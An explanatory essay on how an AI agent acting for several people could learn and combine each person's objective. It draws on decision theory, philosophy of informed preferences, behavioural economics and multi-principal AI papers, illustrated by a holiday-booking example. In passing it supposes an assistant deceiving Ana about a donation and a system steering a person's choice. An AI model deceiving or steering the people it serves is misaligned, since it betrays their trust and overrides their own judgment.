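# Recovering each person's objective when one AI agent serves several people

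## The setting: one agent, several people, and an unknown objective for each

An AI agent is a computer system that takes actions towards a goal with limited human involvement, whereas an ordinary chatbot only produces text. OpenAI released its first agent, Operator, in January 2025. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes a program that orders groceries, reserves restaurant tables and books flights by typing and clicking in a web browser. The terms "principal" and "agent" are much older than these systems. In common law, a principal is a person who agrees that someone else, the agent, will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Economists use the same terms when they study delegated work. An AI agent's principals are the people on whose behalf it acts, and a principal's objective is what that person wants the agent to bring about.

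One agent can have several principals. In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) give the examples of a couple who buy a domestic robot and then issue conflicting commands, and of two nations that deploy a powerful AI system together. Such an agent has to find out what each principal wants and combine those objectives into one course of action. Economists and philosophers have studied how to combine objectives for more than two hundred years, under the name of social choice theory. But the agent has to learn the objectives first, because any rule for combining them needs them as input.

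### Ana and Ben

Take a constructed example. Ana and Ben ask an AI assistant to book one holiday for the two of them, on the coast, in the mountains or in a city. Suppose that numbers on a common scale capture what each of them truly wants:

| | Ana | Ben | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Mountains | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| City | 0 | 6 | 6 |

If the assistant adds the two columns, it should book the mountains, which is neither person's first choice. Picking the option that is best for whoever does worse gives the same answer here, since the lower number is 5 for the mountains and 0 for the other two.

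Knowing how each person ranks the options would not have been enough. If Ana's value for the mountains were 2 instead of 6, her ranking would be the same, but the mountains would total 7 and the coast would win with 10. So the assistant needs to know how much Ana prefers the coast, and it is not obvious what "how much" means when we can observe only which option she prefers.

### From preferences to numbers

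A preference is a comparison between outcomes. Ana prefers the coast to the mountains if she considers the coast more desirable. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. If only the ranking matters, any numbers in the right order will work, so 10, 6 and 0 represent the same preferences as 3, 2 and 1.

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, gave meaning to the gaps between the numbers by using lotteries, which are options whose outcome depends on chance with known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the method with three destinations, Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff, in rising order of preference. If a traveller likes a guaranteed trip to Bangkok exactly as much as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok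 sits three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. By the same method, Ana would be indifferent between a guaranteed week in the mountains and a lottery with a 60% chance of the coast and a 40% chance of the city. Ben, whose best outcome is the city and whose worst is the coast, would give up a guaranteed week in the mountains only for a lottery between those two with a better than five in six chance of the city.

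This assumes that people value a lottery by its expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person chooses between lotteries as if she were maximising the expected value of some utility function if and only if her preferences meet four conditions.

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
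- Transitivity: if she likes the mountains at least as much as the city, and the coast at least as much as the mountains, then she likes the coast at least as much as the city.
- Continuity: for any worst, middle and best option, some mixture of the worst and the best is exactly as good to her as the middle one.
- Independence: if she likes the coast at least as much as the mountains, she still does after someone mixes the same chance of a third outcome into both.

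Each of these can be disputed. Transitivity has the best-known defence, the money pump, in which someone with circular preferences trades each option for the next, pays a little for the last trade, and ends up with her original option and less money. Many people object to continuity because they say they would accept no chance of death for the sake of ten dollars. The usual reply is that the same people accept a small risk of death when they cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar note.

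Whether a person's preferences are complete depends on what a preference is. If it is only a description of what she chooses, her preferences are automatically complete, since she has to choose something. But most philosophers and decision theorists think a preference is a judgment that explains the choice, and a person may not have formed one. Ana might have no view on how a rainy week by the sea compares with a dry one in Vienna.

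Many people violate independence in a way that the French economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Suppose a person makes two choices, each between options that pay according to one ticket drawn from a hundred. In the first choice, one option pays $2,400 whatever the ticket, and the other pays nothing on one ticket, $2,500 on 33 tickets and $2,400 on the remaining 66. Many people take the certain $2,400. The second choice is the same except that the 66 tickets pay nothing under either option, which leaves a 34% chance of $2,400 against a 33% chance of $2,500. Many of the same people now choose the chance of $2,500. No utility function fits both choices. If the utility of nothing is zero, the first choice implies that 0.34 times the utility of $2,400 exceeds 0.33 times the utility of $2,500, and the second implies the reverse. If Ana chooses like this, she has no von Neumann-Morgenstern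 utility function for an assistant to find, though the assistant may still find one that fits most of her choices.

Even when all four conditions hold, the theorem doesn't fix the zero point or the size of the unit on each person's scale. Ana's 10, 6 and 0 could be doubled and increased by one, giving 21, 13 and 1, without changing any of her choices between lotteries. The theorem therefore gives no way to compare one person's numbers with another's. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, two travellers can agree on every lottery while one finds Cardiff a dream come true and the other finds it the least bad option. The common scale in the table above has to be stipulated, because Ana's and Ben's preferences don't determine it.

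Outside games of chance, people seldom know the probabilities attached to their options. In 1954 Leonard Savage extended the approach to choices where people must rely on their own beliefs. If a person's preferences meet his conditions, they determine both a utility function, again up to the choice of zero and unit, and a unique set of probabilities that represents her beliefs. The choices an agent observes therefore depend on both what the person wants and what she believes. If Ben avoids the coast because he wrongly expects rain there, his choices look like those of someone who dislikes the sea.

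### Decisions that take several steps

Booking a holiday takes a series of decisions, which researchers usually model as a Markov decision process. The model specifies the possible states of the world, the actions available to the agent, and the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. It also specifies where the process starts and, in the finite version, how many steps it has. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier. In the holiday example, a state might record the dates still open, the money left and the rooms still available. The assistant could search, send Ana a question, reserve or pay. The transition probabilities would include the risk that a hotel sells out while Ben thinks about his answer.

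A reward function assigns a number to each state and action, and the utility of a course of events is the sum of those numbers. A policy specifies an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation the agent might meet. When the agent gets only partial information about the state, through sensors or messages, the problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

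Step-by-step rewards are convenient, but they limit which preferences can be represented. If Ben likes going to the mountains but not two years in a row, a reward for "this year, mountains" can't capture that preference unless the state also includes last year's trip. A utility function over whole sequences of states can represent it without that addition.

An agent that does not know a principal's objective can assign a probability to each utility function the principal might have. Suppose the assistant gives a 70% chance that Ana values the mountains at 6 and a 30% chance that she values them at 2, and is certain of everything else. Her expected value for the mountains is then 4.8. Adding Ben's 5 gives 9.8, just short of the coast's 10, so a moderate doubt about one of Ana's values is enough to change the booking from the mountains to the coast.

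### Work that starts with the objectives in hand

Much formal work on agents with several principals assumes this difficulty has been solved. Critch and Russell (2017) at least acknowledge in *Servant of Many Masters* that aligning a machine with a single person is already very difficult and "should not be swept under the rug", and that existing methods have only begun to address it. They then assume that each principal's utility function is given. Desai and colleagues, who developed the same setting a year later, likewise proceed by "supposing some adequate solution eventually exists". This is reasonable for a paper about combining objectives, but the setting takes a lot as known.

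In that setting, each principal is represented by a full POMDP, which contains the states she thinks possible, her probabilities for how the world will change and how the agent's sensors will respond, and her utility function over sequences of states. The principals' POMDPs share only the agent's actions, its possible observations and the number of steps. The principals also have common knowledge of the policy they choose, meaning that each knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Critch and Russell also assume that the principals have common knowledge of one another's beliefs when they create the agent, and call that assumption critical.

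The principals look for a Pareto optimal policy, one that nobody can improve for one principal without making it worse for another. Each principal judges policies by the beliefs she holds before the agent acts. The economist John Harsanyi proved earlier that, when principals share the same beliefs, such a policy maximises a weighted sum of their utilities with fixed weights. Desai and colleagues prove that the weights must change when beliefs differ. At each step, the agent multiplies each principal's starting weight by the probability, under that principal's beliefs, of everything the agent has observed so far.

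In their example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value no cake at 0, half at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. With fixed equal weights, the robot always cuts the cake in half, and each person expects 20. With moving weights, a red cake raises Alice's weight to nine times Bob's, so she gets all of it, and a green cake likewise goes to Bob. This arrangement is in effect a bet on the color, and both prefer it because each expects 27.

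The result depends heavily on each person's utilities and beliefs, which somebody has to find out first. If Alice and Bob each valued half a cake at 28, the even split would be better for both than the bet. If each were 60% confident instead of 90%, the bet would be worth only 18 to each of them, less than the 20 they get from sharing. In the paper's experiment, a simulated agent crosses a grid on behalf of two principals who want it to reach different goals and who disagree about whether its moves can fail. It heads for the second principal's goal, then turns towards the first principal's after eight moves without a failed move. The researchers wrote both utility functions and both sets of beliefs into the program, so the experiment tests how the agent combines them, not whether it could have learned them.

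*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) drops part of that assumption. In its model, each person has a private reward function. The agent watches one demonstration from each person, then tries to maximise the sum of everyone's true rewards, which it has to infer. A single person shares the agent's goal and so has every reason to teach it well, but when there are several, each wants the outcome that suits her, which gives her a motive to mislead. The model still assumes that every person has a reward function and that adding up different people's functions makes sense.

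### What the assistant has to go on

Ana and Ben's assistant never sees the table. It has a record of their past trips, remarks from their messages, and their answers to its questions. Suppose the record shows three holidays in the mountains and one on the coast, all booked from a joint account. Ana once wrote that she is happy anywhere as long as Ben enjoys himself. When asked, Ben says "city", though he has never booked a city trip. Each piece of evidence raises a question that more computing power alone would not answer.

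- What would a correct answer about Ana even be: what she would pick tonight, what she would pick after reading up on all three places, or how the week would actually go for her?
- If part of her liking for a destination is pleasure at Ben's enjoyment, does adding Ben's own value count his enjoyment twice?
- Did they go to the mountains because they like mountains, because it was cheap, or because they went there the year before?
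- Should the assistant believe what Ben says or what he has done?
- Which further questions are worth asking, and how far do the answers depend on the wording?
- Whose choice was a booking from a joint account?
- Where could a common scale for Ana's 10 and Ben's 6 come from?
- Ben may guess that the assistant adds up the numbers. If he then claims that the city is worth 20 to him and the mountains nothing, he gets the city. How would the assistant know?
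- How sure does it have to be before it pays a deposit that it cannot get back?
- And if a week in the mountains, or the assistant's own suggestions, would change what Ana wants, which Ana is it booking for?

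## What a person's true objective could mean

Before Ana and Ben's assistant can learn what Ana wants, someone has to decide what counts as a correct answer. It could be what she would choose if the assistant showed her the options, what she sincerely says she wants, what she would want if she knew more and thought clearly, or what would be good for her. These usually coincide, but they differ in three cases.

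Ben says he wants to stop smoking and has asked his doctor for help, but he buys a packet of cigarettes most mornings. The assistant does his shopping.

In Harsanyi's *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he believes it is the best treatment. In fact, medicine A is the best treatment, and B would do almost nothing for his kind of pneumonia.

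Carla spent twenty years looking after relatives in a house she could seldom leave. She stopped wanting to travel long ago, and when the assistant asks, she truthfully says she would rather stay at home. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference, because she has adjusted her wishes to what she could get. They usually compare it to the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour.

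| The assistant aims at | Ben | Ron | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person would choose | Buys cigarettes | Gets B | Books nothing |
| What the person sincerely says | Buys none | Gets B | Books nothing |
| What the person would want if well informed | Buys none, if his wish to quit survives reflection | Gets A | Depends on what she would want if she knew what a trip would be like for her |
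| What is good for the person | Probably buys none | Gets A | Possibly books a trip, whatever she says |

Choices are the easiest of these to observe, and economists often identify preferences with them. But choices can rest on mistakes. Ron would choose B only because he is wrong about what it does. A less obvious problem is that choices can conflict. Ben buys cigarettes, but he also goes to the doctor about them. An assistant that infers Ben's objective from his choices has to decide which of them to count, and the choices alone don't determine that.

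A sincere statement can reflect more thought than a purchase does. In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), the philosopher Daniel Hausman defines a preference as a person's ranking of two options once she has considered everything she thinks relevant to their value. If Ben has judged smoking this way, asking him is a better way to learn his judgment than watching what he buys at the kiosk. But his statements, like his choices, depend on what he believes, and people can also be sincerely wrong about themselves. Harsanyi mentions people who pretend to have a fashionable taste until they convince themselves they have it.

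### Why welfare is a different target

Welfare means how well a person's life goes for her. Amartya Sen argued for separating it from preference in his 1977 essay *Rational Fools*. He distinguished sympathy, where another person's suffering makes you feel worse, from commitment, where you act against the suffering because you think it is wrong, even if doing so leaves you worse off. Suppose Ana asks the assistant to send her holiday money to a flood appeal, knowing she would enjoy the holiday more. An assistant that aims at her welfare has a reason to book the holiday anyway, while one that aims at her objective, in the sense of what she wants it to bring about, sends the money.

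Hausman goes further, as Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) explain in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. He holds that a person's well-being never consists in satisfying her preferences, even when they are informed and rational. Her preferences are only evidence about her well-being, and they are good evidence when she has her own interests in mind and judges them well. An assistant can therefore learn something from Ana's donations about what she wants done, but very little about how well her life is going.

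Aiming at welfare also requires a theory of what makes a life go well. In Carla's case, the assistant would have to act on that theory even though it conflicts with both her choices and her words.

### The argument for informed preferences

Informed preferences are attractive because an assistant that followed them could correct Ron without overruling people whenever it thought it knew better. Harsanyi (1977) argues for them in four steps in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*.

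1. The ultimate standard for what is good or bad for a person is her own wants and preferences. He calls this principle preference autonomy.
2. People sometimes want things that are bad for them, because they have a fact wrong, reason carelessly or feel too strongly at that moment to think.
3. Given the first step, "bad for them" can only mean that the want conflicts with what the same person prefers at some deeper level.
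4. Her deeper preferences are the ones she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind that favours rational choice.

Harsanyi uses the term "true preferences", and in later work "informed preferences", for what a person would want in conditions that seldom or never hold. He concludes that ethics should count these preferences instead of the ones she shows in her behaviour. Nobody can observe them directly, because the conditions are so rarely met, if ever.

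Other philosophers specify the conditions differently. Richard Brandt required only available information, as Rosati (1995) notes. Peter Railton asked what a fully informed version of the person would want her actual self to want. His version handles a problem with simply asking what the person would want if she were fully informed. A fully informed Ana would have no use for a guidebook, but she would advise the real Ana to buy one.

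None of this presumes that Ben should stop smoking. In Harsanyi's example of drug addiction, if an addict decides after careful thought that he would be better off without the drug, and shows that he is serious by, for example, seeking treatment, then his informed preference is to quit, even if he gives in to nearly every urge. If he decides just as carefully that he would be better off continuing, his informed preference is to continue. On Harsanyi's account, people can reach opposite conclusions about taking an addictive drug and all be right about themselves. Most people with a painful terminal illness would presumably choose to keep taking painkillers that might addict them, while Freud refused strong ones in his last illness because he preferred thinking in torment to not thinking clearly.

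Carla is a harder case, because the fourth step removes errors of fact and reasoning, and she may have made none. Perhaps she would want a week in the mountains if she could vividly imagine it. But twenty years at home may have changed what she enjoys as well as what she expects, and in that case full information wouldn't change her wish. Someone who distrusts her wish because of how it arose needs a standard beyond informed preferences.

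### Objections to each end of the argument

Even critics of the conclusion grant the intuitive appeal of the first step. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, calls the attraction of tying a person's good to her own motivations undeniable. But Ng, in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, argues that Harsanyi's reasons for moving from actual to informed preferences also support moving from informed preferences to happiness. Ng thinks that if we may discount preferences that neglect a person's future welfare, then welfare is what ultimately matters.

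Harsanyi had already given reasons to resist a happiness standard. People want real love and respect, and they would not accept an illusion of them that felt exactly the same. Parents make sacrifices for their children mainly for the children's happiness and only secondarily for their own. These points are especially strong when an agent acts on someone's behalf. An assistant that aimed only at Ana's happiness could keep her money and tell her that the money had reached the flood victims.

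David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) argues against the fourth step. We check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, a flat battery would not matter. Similarly, if a person's desires make things good for her, there seems to be no reason to improve the desires first. Enoch suspects that people who want to improve them are assuming some fact about her good that is independent of her desires, which contradicts the first step.

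Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that the independent fact concerns the option and what it would be like. The organiser of an ice cream tasting can have people cleanse their palates between flavours without any view about which flavour ought to win. A desire that depends on a false picture of something is, in a sense, not a desire for that thing. This seems right about Ron. The assistant can tell him what B does without having an opinion about which medicine he should want.

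But Sobel had earlier raised a more serious difficulty. *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel 1994) argues that the approach is unworkable because nobody could have full information about all the lives open to her. His best-known example is the first kiss. Someone who has kissed many times can no longer experience a kiss as a person who has never kissed anyone. Gwern's outline of the argument, *Against utilitarianism*, distinguishes two ways an idealised judge might try to gain full information. If she lives through the possible lives one after another and remembers them, the earlier ones change what the later ones are like for her. If she forgets each life before starting the next, her verdicts at different times may disagree, and something has to weigh them against one another. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's diagnosis that the limitations full information would remove help shape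 our capacity to value things.

Most of the replies argue for a lower standard. Gwern objects that the argument requires a judge who never errs, which no moral system could provide. The philosopher Stephen Campbell argues that a rough ranking of lives is enough, as it is when we compare flavours of ice cream. Anton Tupa doubts that a judge needs to know what a life feels like from the inside to evaluate it. One commenter on Gwern's outline suggests that if some well-informed versions of a person would recommend one life and others a different one, the two lives are incomparable for her.

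These replies are enough to defend a modest version, and an assistant seldom needs more. Ron already wants to get well and lacks only one fact about how to do so, so we can see that he should have A without comparing all his possible lives. The difficulty returns when information would change what a person wants for its own sake, as it might for Carla. What she would prefer can then depend on which facts she hears, how vividly she imagines them and perhaps the order in which she learns them, so there may be no single ranking that counts as her informed preference.

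### When the question changes the answer

All of this assumes that Ana has a preference, however well hidden, before anyone asks about it. Evidence from psychology casts doubt on that.

In experiments that began in the early 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets with similar expected winnings. One bet in each pair gave a high chance of a small prize, and the other a low chance of a large prize. People chose between the bets, and on a separate occasion they put a price on each. Many chose the safer bet but put the higher price on the riskier one, a pattern known as preference reversal.

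Some invented numbers show why this is a problem. Suppose Ben would choose a 90% chance of $10 over a 10% chance of $90, but would sell the first bet for no less than $8 and the second for no less than $12. His prices imply that he prefers the second bet, which contradicts his choice. No utility function fits both, and an assistant that learned from his prices would pick a different bet for him from one that learned from his choices.

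The same thing happens with ordinary goods. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) in which some students chose between a coffee mug and each of a range of sums of money. Others first received the mug as a gift and then said at which of the same prices they would sell it back. Both groups could leave with either a mug or a given sum, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 for those who chose and $7.12 for those who sold. In a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen (1998), workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Whatever the time of delivery, they picked unhealthy snacks more often when choosing in the late afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier, than just after lunch.

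It is hard to argue that receiving the mug a minute earlier is a good reason to value it at more than twice as much. But, as Infante and colleagues point out, we can recognise that the gap is irrational without knowing whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values. In the three-stage model they propose, a person evaluates the options by each of the concepts that matter to her, trades those evaluations off where she can, and then decides. Ana might judge the coast better for rest and the mountains better for company with Ben. How much company counts against rest may depend on the kind of week she has had, so her preference could change even if her evaluations stay the same.

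### The inner rational agent

Many economists respond to such findings by treating the inconsistencies as mistakes and reconstructing what the person would have chosen without them. Hausman calls this preference purification. Infante and colleagues describe one version, by Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker (2001), for a doctor who has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient had answered a survey about risky treatments, but the answers contradict one another. The method fits the answers to a model in which people distort probabilities and give losses extra weight. It then removes both distortions, as expected utility theory prescribes, and uses the corrected preferences to choose the treatment. An AI agent could do the same with a person's booking history, but the corrected preferences it aimed to satisfy might not match anything the person has ever chosen or said.

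Infante and colleagues object that this method presupposes an "inner rational agent", a reasoner with complete and consistent preferences inside a shell of faulty psychology. Nobody has explained how such a reasoner would arrive at its preferences. They illustrate the difficulty with Joe, who takes either cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of the cafeteria counter. They then ask whether the cake's position would still affect SuperReasoner, who is exactly like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all the information ever published.

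SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If Joe's values determine how to weigh health against enjoyment, SuperReasoner will work out the answer. But Joe's values may not settle this, and then more intelligence won't help. SuperReasoner still feels Joe's inclination towards whatever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning if he follows it. If being rational required a fixed preference, he would have to make one up, and Infante and colleagues see little sense in saying that Joe had it all along.

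The criticism does not apply to every correction. Infante and colleagues accept that people who pick the more expensive of two tariffs for identical electricity have made a mistake, because everyone would rather pay less for the same thing. Ron's case is similar. In *'On the Econ within'* (2016), their reply to Hausman, they also acknowledge that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticise.

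*The Econ within or the Econ above* gives a more direct defence. It relies on structural rationality, meaning that a person's attitudes fit together, instead of procedural rationality, which concerns how she reasons. One can then purify preferences without assuming a hidden reasoner who holds them. This answers the charge of bad psychology but helps less with the mug example, because a student can become consistent either by raising the lower value or by lowering the higher one.

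Bernheim and Rangel (2009), whose work Infante and colleagues also describe, offer a more cautious rule. They discard choices that people made when they could not attend to the options or process the information. They then accept a preference only if it holds however the options are presented, and leave the rest open. Suppose the least Ana would accept for a mug varies between $3 and $7 depending on how the question is worded. Her assistant could turn down an offer of $2 and accept one of $9. Between $3 and $7 it would have no preference to act on, which is why Infante and colleagues call the criterion "rather unhelpful". But an agent that can ask or wait can still use the rule to identify which choices the person's known preferences don't settle.

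### Incomplete preferences

When a person's preferences violate completeness, she has what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preferential gaps, pairs of options where she neither prefers one nor finds them equally good. Ana's rainy week by the sea and dry week in Vienna may be such a pair. A small improvement to one option helps to distinguish a gap from a tie. If she found the two weeks equally good, $10 off the hotel in Vienna would make her prefer Vienna, so if she still has no preference after the discount, she has a gap.

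A utility function cannot represent incomplete preferences because it assigns each option a number. If two options have different numbers, the function ranks one above the other. If they have the same number, any improvement to one makes it rank higher, but a person with incomplete preferences may still prefer neither. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments by Cettolin and Riedl (2019) and by Nielsen and Rigotti (2023) as evidence that people have incomplete preferences, and conclude that a utility function can at best approximate what a person prefers.

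One explanation for such gaps is that people's values have no common measure. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) relies on Isaiah Berlin's claim that some conflicts between values have no correct weights to discover. If Berlin is right, a gap differs from ordinary uncertainty about a person. An assistant that assigns probabilities to Ana's possible values for the mountains assumes that one of those values is correct, but where she has a gap, none of them is.

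Some decision theorists use a version of the money pump to argue that a rational person would close the gaps in her preferences. Ana has the week in Vienna with the discount, and someone offers her the week by the sea. She has no preference between them, so she swaps. He then offers Vienna at full price. She has no preference between that and the sea either, so she swaps again and ends up with something worse than she started with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Elliott Thornley's reply, which Petersen (2023) developed formally, that she can avoid the loss by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. After giving up Vienna with the discount, she would refuse Vienna at full price. This rule makes her choices depend on what she has refused before, so an observer who saw only the last refusal might wrongly conclude that she prefers the sea.

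If a person's preferences are incomplete, the agent's target is a partial ranking. The agent can rule out any option that the person finds worse than another available one, but several may remain, and it still has to choose one.

### Standards for the role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant. They use the term preferentism for four assumptions: people approximately maximise a utility function; rational agents, including AI systems, should maximise one; a system aligned with one person should satisfy her preferences; and a system aligned with several people should satisfy an aggregate of theirs. They argue that the last two fail because preferences are incomplete, change over time and conflict across contexts. Aggregating what people report also may not reflect their welfare or which actions would be acceptable.

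They propose that an AI system should instead follow standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on. For an assistant that serves one person, this means acting as a good assistant would. Such a standard might require the assistant to ask Ben once whether cigarettes belong on the shopping list and then to respect his answer. For Carla, it might permit the assistant to mention a trip but not to book one.

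This changes what the agent aims at, but the agent still has to find out what each person wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that judging whether an action is helpful involves estimating the goals of the person it is meant to help. An assistant with excellent standards still can't book a good holiday for Ana if it doesn't know whether she likes mountains. But it has less to learn, because it no longer needs a scale that covers everything she might care about.

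People who want to keep utility functions can accept much of the criticism and defend them as approximations. Harsanyi conceded in 1977 that behaviour is seldom consistent enough to count as fully rational. He argued that it comes close enough in much of economic life and politics that models assuming full rationality can explain and predict a surprising amount. A utility function is also compact. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that a list of comparisons would give an agent little or no guidance in a situation the list does not cover. They also grant that people are usually willing to trade off their values within a single context, so a local utility function fits their preferences there.

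The strongest argument for utility functions is that an agent has to act. Suppose it keeps several values separate and rules out every option that is worse than another on all of them. According to Spizzirri, it must then use some implicit weighting to choose among the remaining options, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person each time. He takes this as a reason to doubt that any fixed set of weights can capture human values. A defender of utility functions can instead conclude that if the agent is going to use weights anyway, it is better to write them down where Ana can see and correct them.

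The defenders' argument seems stronger for a holiday booking. Ana makes such trade-offs every year, and an error would only give her a mediocre week. The approximation is much less safe for a decision like emigration, where a system that assigns numbers will favour one country even if the person has not formed a preference between them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry that the system might then steer the person towards that country. The system could not tell from the number alone that a preference was missing, so an agent that uses a utility function also needs a record of the comparisons the person has not made.

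## Wishes about the other principals

Ana once wrote that she is happy anywhere as long as Ben enjoys himself. If she means it, the assistant's description of what she wants has to include how Ben's week goes. Other wishes about him could be less friendly. She might envy him if he had the better holiday, or want him to have a bad one because they have quarrelled. She might also have views about how he should live, and want him not to drink on the trip even though his drinking doesn't affect her. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) gives wishes about other people's private behaviour, and malicious wishes to see them fail, as reasons not to align AI systems with whatever preferences people's behaviour reveals.

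The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished two kinds of preference about a policy. A personal preference is for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, and an external preference is about which ones other people get. One of his examples is a law school that excludes black applicants. A white applicant may favour the policy because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises black people, which is an external one. His support for the policy looks the same either way. Dworkin's definition of external preferences also covers kind ones, such as Ana's wish that Ben enjoys himself.

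### Caring factors

Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, gives a simple formula for such wishes. A person's total utility is her own wellbeing plus a caring factor times the other person's wellbeing. "Own wellbeing" covers things like warmth, food and safety, which are desirable without reference to anyone else's life. For two people:

Ana's utility = Ana's wellbeing + *a* × Ben's wellbeing

Ben's utility = Ben's wellbeing + *b* × Ana's wellbeing

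If *a* is positive, Ana will give up some of her own wellbeing to increase Ben's. If it is zero, she doesn't care how he fares. If it is negative, she benefits when his wellbeing falls, even if nothing else changes for her. Russell calls this negative altruism.

If the numbers for the three destinations measure each person's own wellbeing and Ben's caring factor is zero, the sum of the two utilities depends on Ana's caring factor.

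| | Coast | Mountains | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's own wellbeing | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Ben's own wellbeing | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Sum if Ana's factor is 0 | 10 | 11 | 6 |
| Sum if Ana's factor is 0.5 | 10 | 13.5 | 9 |
| Sum if Ana's factor is -0.5 | 10 | 8.5 | 3 |

With a factor of 0.5, Ana's utility for the mountains is 6 plus half of Ben's 5, or 8.5. Adding Ben's own 5 gives 13.5. This sum counts Ben's wellbeing one and a half times, because half of it is also included in Ana's utility, and the mountains still score higher. With a factor of -0.5, Ben's wellbeing counts only half and the coast scores higher. Any factor below -0.2 changes the booking to the coast, so even mild ill will from Ana is enough to send Ben to the place he likes least.

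A single factor leaves some wishes out. It accounts only for how well Ben's week goes, so it can't express Ana's wish that he doesn't drink. Russell also points out that some people want to avoid severe inequality even if that lowers the total. At the coast, Ana gets 10 and Ben gets nothing, so if she is one of these people, that gap gives her a reason to avoid it.

### When each person's utility depends on the other's

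In Russell's formula, Ana cares about Ben's own wellbeing. She might instead care about his utility, which includes any pleasure he takes in hers. If Ben cares about her utility too, each person's utility depends on the other's. Russell avoids this version because it is circular, though he grants that it sometimes has stable solutions. *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (Bergstrom, 1999) studies when such a system gives each person a unique utility for every way of dividing things up.

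For two people, substituting one equation into the other gives:

Ana's utility = (Ana's wellbeing + *a* × Ben's wellbeing) / (1 - *ab*)

Ben's utility has the same form. If both factors are 0.5, the divisor is 0.75, and the mountains are worth about 11.3 to Ana and 10.7 to Ben. Ana's pleasure pleases Ben, which pleases Ana again, but each round adds a quarter as much as the one before, so the total stays finite.

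If both factors are 1, the equations have no solution, because for the mountains Ana's utility would have to be 6 more than Ben's and Ben's would have to be 5 more than hers. If both factors are 1.2, there is a solution, but it gives a week that is pleasant for both a utility of about -27 for Ana and -28 for Ben. If neither factor is negative, the equations give sensible utilities only when the product of the factors is less than one.

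Bergstrom shows that the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices covers well-behaved systems with any number of people. In its simplest form, the condition is that each person's weights on everyone else's utility add up to less than one. This condition is harder to meet with more principals. Two friends who each put a weight of 0.5 on the other's utility meet it, but if three friends each put 0.5 on each of the other two, each person's weights add up to one and the equations generally have no solution.

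For Ana and Ben's booking, the circularity changes neither person's ranking of the destinations, nor the ranking of the sums, as long as the product of their factors is below one. The divisor then scales both people's numbers by the same factor for every destination. So no choice of holiday could show whether Ana cares about Ben's wellbeing or about his utility. With three people, the difference can affect choices. If Ben brings his sister, and Ana cares about his utility but not directly about the sister, Ana's choices will still favour the sister a little, because Ben's utility depends partly on his sister's happiness.

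### What a booking made in company shows

Suppose Ana's factor is 0.5 and the assistant learns from the trips she books for herself and Ben. Her utilities for those trips are 10, 8.5 and 3. If she didn't care about Ben and her own wellbeing from the trips were 10, 8.5 and 3, she would make exactly the same choices, even between lotteries. To count Ben's wellbeing only once, the assistant has to subtract his share from her utilities in the first case but not the second, and it can't tell from these bookings which case it is in.

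Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the same problem by distinguishing welfare preferences, which concern only a person's own welfare, from all-things-considered preferences, which also include social and moral considerations. Harsanyi's theorem about adding up utilities applies most naturally to welfare preferences, but an AI system can elicit preferences of any kind.

The assistant could look for choices where Ben's stake changes but Ana's doesn't. It might check where Ana goes when Ben stays at home, or whether she would pay for a better seat for him on a flight she isn't taking. Her solo trips are imperfect evidence, though, because she may like the mountains mainly for the walks with Ben.

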